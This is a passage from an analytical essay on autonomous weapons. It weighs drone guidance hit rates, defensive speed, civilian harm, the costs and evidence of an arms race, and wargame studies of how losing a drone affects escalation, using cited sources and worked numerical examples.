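| With terminal guidance (CSIS) | $600 | 75% | $800 |

Guidance therefore saves about three-quarters of the cost per hit for a typical pilot and about a third for Jajcay's team. Both estimates depend on the 75% figure that CSIS took from interviews. A hit may also be worth less than it appears. Most of the team's missions were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already struck, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. Fewer than 10% of missions achieved something no other weapon could have done.

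*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine has since adopted terminal guidance on a large scale, for short-range drones in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, and that the guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay. Widespread use suggests that Ukrainian units find guidance valuable, but it doesn't show how much guidance raises the hit rate. The Australian Army Research Centre has observed that systematic study of Ukraine's experience with uncrewed weapons lags behind their use.

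Weapons that choose their own targets are a further step. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that Russian and Ukrainian drones still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

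Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy if they trail a fibre-optic cable, often many kilometres long, in place of a radio link. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share of such drones at 32% of Ukraine's and 24% of Russia's. Jajcay reports that a drone with ten kilometres of cable costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, is said to be harder to fly and can't easily circle a target. Where a cable would work, the benefit of autonomy is a cheaper and more agile drone, so an appraisal shouldn't credit autonomy with the whole difference between a hit and a jammed drone.

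### Speed in defence

Autonomy's clearest military advantage is in tasks where people react too slowly. Guns such as the American Phalanx protect ships from missiles and aircraft. According to Horowitz, an operator normally picks the targets for these guns, but can switch them to automatic when there are too many threats to handle, and can still stop them. More than two dozen armed forces have such systems. Müller mentions a German system that protects tanks and reacts in under 400 milliseconds. When a defence has to react that fast, waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean being hit, so remote control is not a realistic alternative.

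Ukraine's air defences show how much a higher interception rate can help a defender. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reported that the rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026. About 20 of every 100 incoming weapons got through in December and ten in March, so Russia would have had to launch about twice as many to get the same number through. These figures don't show how much autonomy contributed, because they cover air defence as a whole and Ukraine's Defence Ministry credited both new systems and improvements to older ones.

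Parts of Ukraine's air defence still seem to depend on communications. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported in October that disruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened recent gains in intercepting jet-powered drones. An interceptor that could finish its attack without a link would be less vulnerable to such disruptions, which is a reason to expect more autonomy in air defence.

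### Accuracy and civilian harm

CSIS and Jajcay report how often drones hit the targets their pilots chose. These hit rates don't measure how many civilians the drones killed, and better aim spares civilians only if the army is trying to avoid hitting them.

The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, listed 117 Russian strikes with first-person-view (FPV) drones on civilian targets in Ukraine between August and December 2025. The targets included homes, buses, ambulances and people walking along roads. The institute describes the list as a sample, and Ukrainian officials reported all of the strikes, so it relies on one side's accounts. But the pilots could see what they were about to hit, and the institute concludes that Russian forces chose many of these targets deliberately. It also cites a UN finding that 95% of civilian harm from drone strikes in January 2025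 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, although the two sides had roughly similar numbers of drones.

Humans piloted these drones, so the strikes don't show that autonomous weapons would treat civilians worse. But they do show a limit to Arkin's argument. Machines without fear or anger would prevent killings that result from those emotions, but an army that wants to terrorise a town can program its machines to do so. Suppose an army kills 60% of its civilian victims deliberately and the rest by mistake. Machines that halved the mistaken killings would reduce civilian deaths by only 20%.

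### Which benefits survive imitation

Comparing the outcomes when neither side, one side, and both sides have the weapon shows whether a benefit is a relative advantage. In a hypothetical example of the higher hit rate, two equal armies each send 1,000 drones a month against the other's soldiers, and each hit kills one soldier. The hit rate is 15% without guidance and 75% with it.

| Who has guidance | A's soldiers killed | B's soldiers killed | Total |
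|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Only A | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| Both | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |

While only A has guidance, it kills 600 more soldiers than it loses. That advantage disappears when B catches up, and A then loses five times as many soldiers as it did at the start. Real armies would adapt, for instance by keeping more people away from the front, so losses might not rise this far, but neither side would be ahead.

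By contrast, the benefit of fewer mistakes grows when both armies let machines choose targets. Suppose each army carries out 1,000 attacks and accidentally kills 40 civilians, or 25 if it uses the machines. The total is 80 civilians when neither army uses them, 65 when one does and 50 when both do, so the number of lives saved doubles when the second army adopts them. The benefit disappears if machines make attacking so much easier that each army attacks 60% more often, because each then kills 40 civilians again.

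The same comparison sorts the other benefits:

| Benefit | When both sides have the weapons |
|---|---|
| More hits on the enemy | Cancels, and both sides may lose more soldiers |
| Working despite jamming | Cancels, because jammers stop protecting either side |
| Fewer own casualties | Survives if machines replace soldiers at the front; may reverse if they hunt the soldiers who remain |
| Fewer killings from error, fear or revenge | Survives if both armies want it and don't attack much more often |
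| Less trauma for operators | Survives |
| Faster defence against missiles | Survives until attackers find a way round it |
| Lower cost | Survives only if the two sides don't spend the savings on more weapons |
| Help for outnumbered defenders | Partly survives if people are the main shortage |

Help for outnumbered defenders is the hardest benefit to classify as military or humanitarian. In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (Atlantic Council, 2023), the defence analyst T. X. Hammes argued that drones had been essential to Ukraine's ability to hold its own against larger forces. Hammes expected autonomy to end drones' reliance on a vulnerable radio link and let an army use thousands of them at once. Hammes considered it unethical to send citizens to war without such weapons. Wood (2022) argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* that these weapons can also need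 fewer operators, and that allies could send them to a victim of aggression without sending troops.

Suppose a defender has 100,000 soldiers and an attacker has 300,000. If each side adds machines that do the work of 200,000 soldiers, the attacker's advantage falls from three to one to five to three. If the attacker can build three times as many machines as the defender, the ratio stays at three to one. The benefit depends on whether the defender is short of people or of factories. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, but the Institute for the Study of War estimates that Ukraine built nearly three million FPV drones in 2025, compared with Russia's two million. The same machines would also help an aggressor that was short of recruits, so they benefit the world only if defenders gain more from them than aggressors do.

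A relative advantage is useful only while it lasts, though even a few months can be enough to win a battle or save a town. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, while encryption makes the software much harder to copy.

A rival can also respond to a weapon without copying it. Ukraine's air defences can protect its cities whether or not Russia has equally good ones, but Russia can respond with faster drones. In September 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones. The other 45% were getting through, compared with 10% across all types of weapon in March. According to President Zelenskyy, Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

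## Estimating the costs of the race itself

When Ukraine shoots down more drones and Russia responds with faster ones, both countries spend money, but the balance between them stays roughly the same. This spending is the most visible cost of an arms race, but racing can also do other harm. Armies may rush weapons into use before they finish testing them, the weapons may spread to weaker states and armed groups, secrecy may hold back useful research, and the build-up may make war more likely. Some of this would happen without a race, so an appraisal should count only the part that racing adds.

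### Whether this is an arms race

In an arms race, rivals arm in response to each other, and faster than usual. A country that replaces old tanks on schedule isn't racing, and neither is one that arms quickly for its own reasons, such as prestige. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

A common numerical test for an arms race comes from *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979). Military spending normally grows by 4–5% a year after inflation, while in a race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20–25%. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test to military AI and concluded that there was no race. One estimate put the Pentagon's 2020 spending on AI research at $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share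 at roughly 1% and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition" over which military could use the technology better.

But a small part of a budget can grow as fast as in an arms race. Scharre's own examples of real arms races include the one before the First World War, when Britain and Germany competed in building warships rather than armies as a whole.

US budget requests for drones have since grown very fast. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, it sought $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics, plus $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed combat aircraft. The total rose from $16.5 billion to $74.6 billion,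 about four and a half times as much. The 2027 categories are broader, but even without the $21 billion and the $13.5 billion for logistics, the request is nearly two and a half times the 2026 total.

The budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was more than 240 times what the office had received the year before. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts", so part of the increase comes from moving existing work under one heading rather than new spending.

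Congress will decide whether the whole American military budget grows at an arms-race pace. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the full request at $1.5 trillion, 42% above the current year's budget. Of this, $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Without that money the increase would be about 9% before inflation, just short of Wallace's 10% threshold. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget, which would push the increase above the threshold if Congress approved the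 rest of the request.

Production is growing too. Hegseth expected "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Ukraine and Russia already build millions of drones, but they use them up daily in their war, so their output is a poor guide to how fast countries at peace are arming.

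China is harder to judge. Its government announced a 7.2% rise in total defence spending for 2025, which falls between Wallace's normal and racing ranges. The total also doesn't show how much went to drones. China's factories matter to the competition whatever its own army buys. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

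By definition, an arms race also requires rivals to respond to each other, and there is less evidence of this than of fast growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the spending by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But a Pentagon general explained the drone request to DefenseScoop by pointing to Ukraine's success in fighting drones with large numbers of cheap drones. An army that buys a weapon because it has seen it work might buy it even if its rivals stopped. Kempkey and colleagues take seriously the objection that much of today's investment is modernisation of this kind, which several countries happen to be carrying out at once.

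The American figures fit a race in drones better than a general arms race, but they are weaker evidence of a race in autonomous weapons. Oliverio's breakdown of the $53.6 billion includes $14.4 billion for defending against drones and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". Some of the $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems will presumably also pay for autonomous functions, but an opponent of autonomous weapons can't treat the whole $53.6 billion as the cost of racing to build them.

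### Money diverted from other uses

The Pentagon's $53.6 billion request for drones is larger than the entire defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel, according to *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets*. The cost of the race is only the part of this spending that the United States would have avoided if its rivals had held back, and what that money would otherwise have bought.

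Suppose the United States spends $40 billion a year on racing, roughly the increase in the main drone budget request, and would otherwise have spent it on public health, saving one life for every $10 million. The race would then result in 4,000 more deaths a year in the United States alone. If China matched the spending, it would suffer a similar kind of loss, and neither country would be ahead. The $10 million figure is invented, but a calculation like this makes it possible to compare spending with battlefield deaths.

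The money may not come from public health. Newsroom America reported that funding for the drones, munitions and missile defence the Senate emphasised could come from other military programmes. In that case the cost is whatever those programmes would have achieved, which might be a lot or very little. Cheap drones could save money if they replaced expensive missiles and aircraft. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. If an appraisal has already counted a lower cost per hit as a benefit, subtracting that saving from the costs here would count it twice.

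The cost also depends on how long the weapons stay useful. Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, which may overlap with the $53.6 billion, and has called it a one-time investment. If that money bought drones that stayed useful for five years, they would cost $10 billion a year, but if rivals learned to defeat them within a year, replacing them would cost $50 billion annually. The general who briefed DefenseScoop said that drones and the defences against them now change within weeks rather than years, so the shorter lifetime may be more realistic for some models. Cheap software updates could extend it, but a country in a race would still have to keep replacing a stockpile of a million drones.

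### Testing cut short

Scharre recounts that the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors because they were under pressure to keep to a schedule. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is good evidence that time pressure leads to skipped tests but only indirect evidence about arms races.

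In remarks quoted by Lawfare, Hegseth said that "speed wins" in military AI and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning machines that don't do quite what people want. Vincent reported that the Autonomous Warfare Command has to reach initial operation by 1 October 2027, a year after Hegseth announced it. That will leave its staff little time to spare, though a deadline for setting up a headquarters doesn't show that anyone will skip weapons tests.

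Skipping tests leaves an army much less sure of how a weapon will perform. Checking that a weapon kills civilians in fewer than one attack in 100 takes about 300 trials. If an army ran only 32% of them, the same share of tests that the V-22's developers ran, it would stop at 96. Even if no civilians were killed in those 96 trials, the army could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about three in 100. A weapon that killed civilians in two attacks in 100, twice the limit, would have about a one-in-seven chance of killing none in 96 trials. Frequent software updates add to the problem because results for one version may not hold for the next.

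As Scharre acknowledges, armed forces have strong reasons to want equipment that works. But they also accept accidents that a civilian industry might not. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32% of military deaths in that period.

Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater risk could be right for a country at war. Suppose a new weapon would save ten lives a month, and another six months of testing would prevent 40 deaths from malfunctions. During a war, waiting would lead to 60 deaths and prevent 40, so the army should field the weapon now. A country at peace can finish the tests, and the delay would lead to deaths only if war broke out in those six months. Ukraine therefore has a much better case for haste than a country preparing for a possible war.

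### Spread to weaker states and armed groups

The closest case with measured data is the spread of military drones in Africa, although these are not generally autonomous weapons. Allen (2025), in *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*, counted at least 31 African countries that had acquired them over two decades, with at least 15 purchase agreements every year since 2020. Armed groups outside government control acquired and used them in nine countries. In 2024, 484 drone strikes on the continent killed 1,176 people. Those strikes were around half of all those recorded there since the first one in 2011.

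Not all of those deaths are additional, because some of the strikes probably replaced shelling or bombing by crewed aircraft, which might have killed more people or fewer. Drones also helped Libya's internationally backed government defeat an offensive against Tripoli in 2020. Anyone counting deaths from the spread of drones should also count any lives such defences saved.

Sudan had 264 of the 484 strikes in 2024, the most of any country, and its army, rather than a militia, has carried out more than 90% of those recorded there since the civil war began. The militia it is fighting has since built up its own arsenal, and from September 2024 it attacked the city of El Fasher with groups of drones. An appraisal that considered only terrorists would miss most of this harm.

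It's less clear that a race between great powers caused the spread. Turkey is Africa's largest supplier, with 32 agreements, and Allen attributes its success partly to buyers who wanted modern weapons from outside the major powers' supply chains. American and Chinese restraint would not have prevented those sales. But China is second, with 27 agreements, and Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann found that its entry into the export market changed who acquired armed drones worldwide. Democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to pursue them from 1994 to 2010, but non-democracies were significantly more likely to from 2011 to 2019, because China had made them easier to buy. A race can add to the spread by creating factories that need customers, but the immediate cause is the decision to export, and a government can restrict exports while continuing to arm itself.

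Criminal groups have quickly learned to use drones even without a state supplier. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. They add that armed groups have so far taken human skill from war zones rather than knowledge of AI.

Autonomy could reduce the skill needed to operate drones. Allen notes that the larger drones take months of training to operate, and terminal guidance has already shortened the training that Ukrainian pilots need. Encrypted software should slow the spread somewhat. If autonomy raised Africa's 2024 death toll from drones by a tenth, about 118 more people would die each year. Nobody can yet say whether a tenth is too high or too low, but the number that matters is the increase in deaths due to autonomy and racing, not the total killed by drones.

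### Harm to open research

The 2015 open letter also warned that AI weapons could provoke a public backlash against AI, which would deprive society of civilian benefits. An arms race could harm research more directly if governments classified results, restricted who could work on them, or discouraged scientists in rival countries from collaborating.

Military secrecy could have a large cost if it slows civilian AI, because the benefits at stake are large. Scharre expects AI's more important long-term advantages to come from civilian uses, including better healthcare and higher productivity, and productivity gains compound over time. To take invented figures, if civilian AI were worth $1 trillion a year and secrecy reduced that by 1%, the loss would be $10 billion a year. But Scharre also points out that private companies make most investments in AI, and that most of these have nothing to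 do with weapons, so military secrecy may affect only a small part of the field. A wide appraisal should include this cost, but it shouldn't decide the result, because it has less evidence behind it than the other costs.

### Whether arms races lead to war

If racing makes a major war even slightly more likely, the expected deaths could outweigh all the other costs combined. Political scientists have tried to measure the link between arms races and war by checking which past disputes between states followed an arms race.

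Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each, Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending to get an index that was high only if both had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with three of the other 71.

The method had two weaknesses. Multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. Two countries building up at 10% each score 10 × 10 = 100, but so do a country building up at 50% and a rival building up at 2%. Wallace also split the world wars into many pairs of enemies and counted each pair as a separate case, so a single war could supply much of the evidence.

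Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, re-examined disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 using a different index and coding. Only 25% of disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and almost 77% of the wars had no such build-up before them. But just 12 disputes followed a build-up, and three of them led to war. If they had escalated as often as the others, one or two would have, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

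Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the disagreement by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. One of the tests, which used Diehl's measure of arms races on a larger set of disputes, gives a sense of the size:

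| Test | Disputes after an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 78 points |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 11 points |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 18 points |

The results of all three tests are in the same direction, but Wallace's is an outlier. Even in Sample's version, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. In some of those cases war was only delayed, since Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years.

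Studies of disputes also leave out any dispute that an arms race prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't. Fear makes the racing rivals more cautious, so they have 20 disputes, five of which lead to war. The other pairs have 60 disputes, six of which lead to war. Disputes between racing rivals escalate to war 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the others, but the racing pairs fight fewer wars. A researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that arms races made war more likely, when they had made it slightly less likely.

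Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 without regard to whether a dispute followed. Rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars than rivals that were not. This is the best evidence in the series against the idea that arming keeps the peace.

A correlation between arms races and wars doesn't establish that the races caused the wars, because states arm when they expect to fight. In an invented example, hostile pairs of states have a 30% chance of war and calm pairs a 5% chance, whether they race or not. Because hostile pairs are more likely to race, the pairs that race go to war more often, even though racing doesn't change their risk.

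| | Racing pairs | Wars among them | Other pairs | Wars among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Calm | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 100 | 10 |

Racing pairs could go to war two and a half times as often as other pairs even if racing had no effect, because leaders who expect a war may arm for it. In that case, a treaty that stopped every race would not prevent any wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) addressed this problem by calling for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to account for it with a statistical model that treats the path to a dispute separately from the path to war, and they still found the link. That makes a purely spurious link less likely, but no model can fully correct for what leaders privately expected, since historians often don't know it.

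Racing probably adds to the risk of war, but probably by less than the raw differences in the table. If half of Sample's 18-point gap came from hostility that already existed, racing would add nine points to the chance that a dispute becomes a war. The one-half share is a guess, and the historical disputes were between states competing in battleships, armies and nuclear missiles. A race in drones may have a different effect, particularly if autonomy changes how readily leaders decide to fight.

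### From past races to this one

Kempkey and colleagues considered this question in an August 2026 study of how smaller wars might raise the risks from advanced AI. They describe Ukraine as a laboratory for autonomous weapons. Russia's Lancet attack drones use commercial computer modules to recognise targets at the end of their flight, and a Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. When such systems work, other armies want them too.

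They consider it close to certain that such wars speed the development and spread of military AI, and likely that arms racing will intensify. But they judge the resulting rise in the probability of a great-power war to be "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Cheap drones have made massed tank attacks extremely expensive, which may help defenders and make attacking less attractive. The competition may also be partly ordinary modernisation, and past races have not reliably led to war. However, they cite research showing that races are most dangerous between established rivals, which the United States and China are.

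The caution seems right, though one reason for it is weaker than it was. Kempkey and colleagues repeat Scharre's argument that military AI spending is far below the level of a real arms race. Scharre used figures from 2020, and the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone request for 2027 is about 5% of its total request. Drone spending and AI spending are different categories, so this doesn't refute Scharre, but spending levels are no longer very reassuring.

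Kempkey and colleagues also warn that their word "likely" describes the direction of a change, not its size. Two people who are certain that racing makes war more likely could therefore have very different estimates of the expected deaths. Suppose a great-power war would kill ten million people. If racing raised its probability from 1% to 1.01%, expected deaths would rise by 1,000, about as many people as drone strikes killed in Africa in 2024. If racing raised the probability to 2%, expected deaths would rise by 100,000.

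## Estimating the effect on the outbreak and escalation of wars

Most weapons in past arms races had people aboard or nearby, so those races are a poor guide to what happens when machines replace people. Leaders may send a machine where they would not send a crew, which would make clashes more frequent. They may also react more calmly to losing a machine, which would keep clashes small. An estimate of expected deaths should include both effects.

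### Frequency, escalation and severity

Expected deaths from clashes between states depend on the number of clashes in a year, *N*, the probability that each one escalates into a war, *p*, and the deaths at each level, *d* in a clash that stays small and *D* in a war:

Expected deaths = *N* × [(1 − *p*) × *d* + *p* × *D*]

In these invented cases, a small clash kills 100 people and a war kills 10,000:

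| | Clashes a year | Chance that each becomes a war | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crewed weapons | 10 | 10% | 10,900 |
| Uncrewed weapons, much calmer responses | 20 | 4% | 9,920 |
| Uncrewed weapons, slightly calmer responses | 20 | 6% | 13,880 |

Uncrewed weapons double the number of clashes in both of the lower rows. They reduce expected deaths if they cut the chance of escalation to 4%, but increase them if they cut it only to 6%. The break-even point is about 4.5%. A lower threshold for fighting therefore doesn't necessarily mean more expected deaths, and proving that leaders use drones more readily than jets would settle only the number of clashes in the first column.

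The chance of escalation matters so much because wars cause most of the deaths. With crewed weapons, nine of the ten clashes stay small and kill a total of 900 people, while the tenth becomes a war and kills 10,000.

### Whether fewer dead soldiers mean more wars

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent. They assume that the weapons will comply with basic military ethics and won't increase civilian casualties, though they consider this optimistic. Their argument then depends only on the weapons replacing soldiers. Like Amoroso and Tamburrini, they reason that fewer military deaths make it politically easier to start a war. A government can then invade a much weaker country without much domestic opposition. It is also more likely to start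 a limited clash with an equally strong country, which could escalate.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as the technology improves, even if civilian deaths fall, because better machines can replace more soldiers. They also expect weaker countries to adapt. A country that can't kill an invader's soldiers loses its usual way of harming the invading country, and may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. The researchers' first recommendation is that armies send autonomous weapons into combat only with a meaningful number of people alongside them on the battlefield. The danger to those soldiers would still make leaders hesitate, but keeping soldiers in danger gives up part of the benefit that supporters want from the weapons.

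They point out that additional wars can outweigh the lives saved in each one, but don't say how many additional wars that would take. The number is easy to derive. Suppose *W* wars each kill *K* people. Autonomous weapons cut the deaths per war by a share *r* and raise the number of wars by a share *g*. Total deaths change from *W* × *K* to *W*(1 + *g*) × *K*(1 − *r*), so they rise only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

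*g* = *r* / (1 − *r*)

| Cut in deaths per war | Rise in the number of wars that cancels it |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 300% |
| 90% | 900% |

If autonomous weapons cut deaths per war by 50%, the number of wars would have to more than double for total deaths to rise. With a 90% cut, it would have to increase more than tenfold. Total deaths may therefore still fall even if these weapons make leaders more willing to go to war.

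But *r* covers everyone who dies, whereas leaders are restrained mainly by deaths on their own side. In the earlier example of the Iraq War, sending only machines would have spared the coalition most of the political damage from casualties, yet a rise of about 3.6% in the number of such wars would have cancelled the gain. The argument is therefore strongest for lopsided wars, in which nearly all the dead are on the other side, and weaker for a war between two armies of machines, where *r* could be large.

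The formula also treats all wars as equally deadly. A government that used to stay out of a conflict for fear of casualties may have had little at stake in it, so the additional wars could be smaller than the rest. If each killed half as many people as the others, the number of wars would have to rise by 67% to cancel a 25% cut in deaths per war.

Nobody has measured *g* for autonomous weapons, and the closest evidence concerns drones. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research finding that American presidents, security officials and members of the public are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. That finding supports the direction of the effect, but sending a drone on a mission doesn't necessarily start a war.

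RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023 at the American research organisation's graduate school, used game theory to model major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs of fighting or raising its political benefits. None of these effects was guaranteed, and each gave America's competitors only a marginal incentive to use force. The United States could offset the risk by improving its own chances of winning and making its forces cheaper to mobilise, because its promise to defend the third country would then be more credible.

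The dissertation also examined public opinion in Russia. In a hypothetical scenario, robots made no significant difference to Russians' support for military intervention, while moral arguments influenced it most. This is evidence against assuming that people will support a war just because machines would fight it. It can't refute Simmons-Edler and colleagues, since it covers only one scenario in one country, and Russian leaders don't depend on voters the way elected governments do.

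### How officers respond to losing a drone

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an officer in the US Air Force reserve, used wargames to test whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes the games, held at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a planning staff at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis.

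In the crisis, the United States was supporting its ally Dakastan in a border dispute with Katunia (both countries are fictional). A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunian territory. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned that the aircraft was a remotely operated Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died.

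| What the teams did or discussed | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned an operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1 (only "if easy") | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

All four teams that lost a drone responded, but they stopped short of a strike. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." One team moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts for future drones and warned that it would use force next time. A third raised the alert level of American forces and sent another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth staged a show of force.

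Of the three teams that lost a crew, two wanted to hit military facilities to weaken Katunia's air defences, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. "The gloves are off," an Army colonel said. Even these teams tried to limit the danger. In one, a member argued for destroying a whole company of missile sites, but the team chose to strike a single site, using an aircraft that would stay in Dakastan's airspace.

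Lin-Greenberg had expected both anger and calculation to matter. Players who lost a crew used angrier language, while those who lost a drone joked about it. But both groups mostly discussed how to prevent the next attack.

Seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would have given exactly those three the crewed aircraft only one time in 35.

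The games were also limited because they compared the loss of a drone with four deaths. An aircraft whose crew survived might have provoked as little retaliation as a drone. Lin-Greenberg tested this by surveying 158 American military officers, varying whether the aircraft was a drone or had a pilot, and whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose one of five increasingly severe responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses for a drone, even compared with cases in which the pilot survived.

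Both the games and the survey measured only the first response to a single attack. Katunia never hit back, so nobody knows which of the proposed strikes would have led to a war. The players also faced no real consequences, and all of them acted as American military staff rather than as elected leaders. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones.

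Two real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Lin-Greenberg (2019) recounts in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions. One reason for the difference is that a government can disown a drone, but it is much harder to disown a jet when another country has the pilot.

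Israel's behaviour in 2018 doesn't fit the wargame results so well. Woodhams and Borrie's *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* describes how Israel brought down an Iranian drone in its airspace that February, then bombed the Iranian forces in Syria that it believed had launched it, losing an F-16 fighter jet. In July it struck Syrian forces after another drone crossed the border. The wargames tested how a country responds to losing its own drone, while Israel was responding to foreign drones entering its airspace. A drone can evidently provoke the country it flies over, and Woodhams and Borrie point out that people on the ground often can't tell whether it is armed and may assume that it is.

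### More clashes that stay small

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, combines such experiments with surveys, archives and case studies. He concludes that drones encourage leaders to use force, but that drone operations are less likely to grow into larger conflicts than similar crewed operations. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about the book, reports that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but only intercepted three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonian airspace in September 2025.

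Clashes become more frequent because countries send drones on missions they would consider too dangerous for a crew, and because their rivals shoot at drones more readily, expecting less retaliation. Lin-Greenberg found signs of the second effect in a separate wargame. The book describes the problem as a "moral hazard", in which people take more risks when the consequences of mistakes are milder for them. Lin-Greenberg also says that drones do not prevent war.

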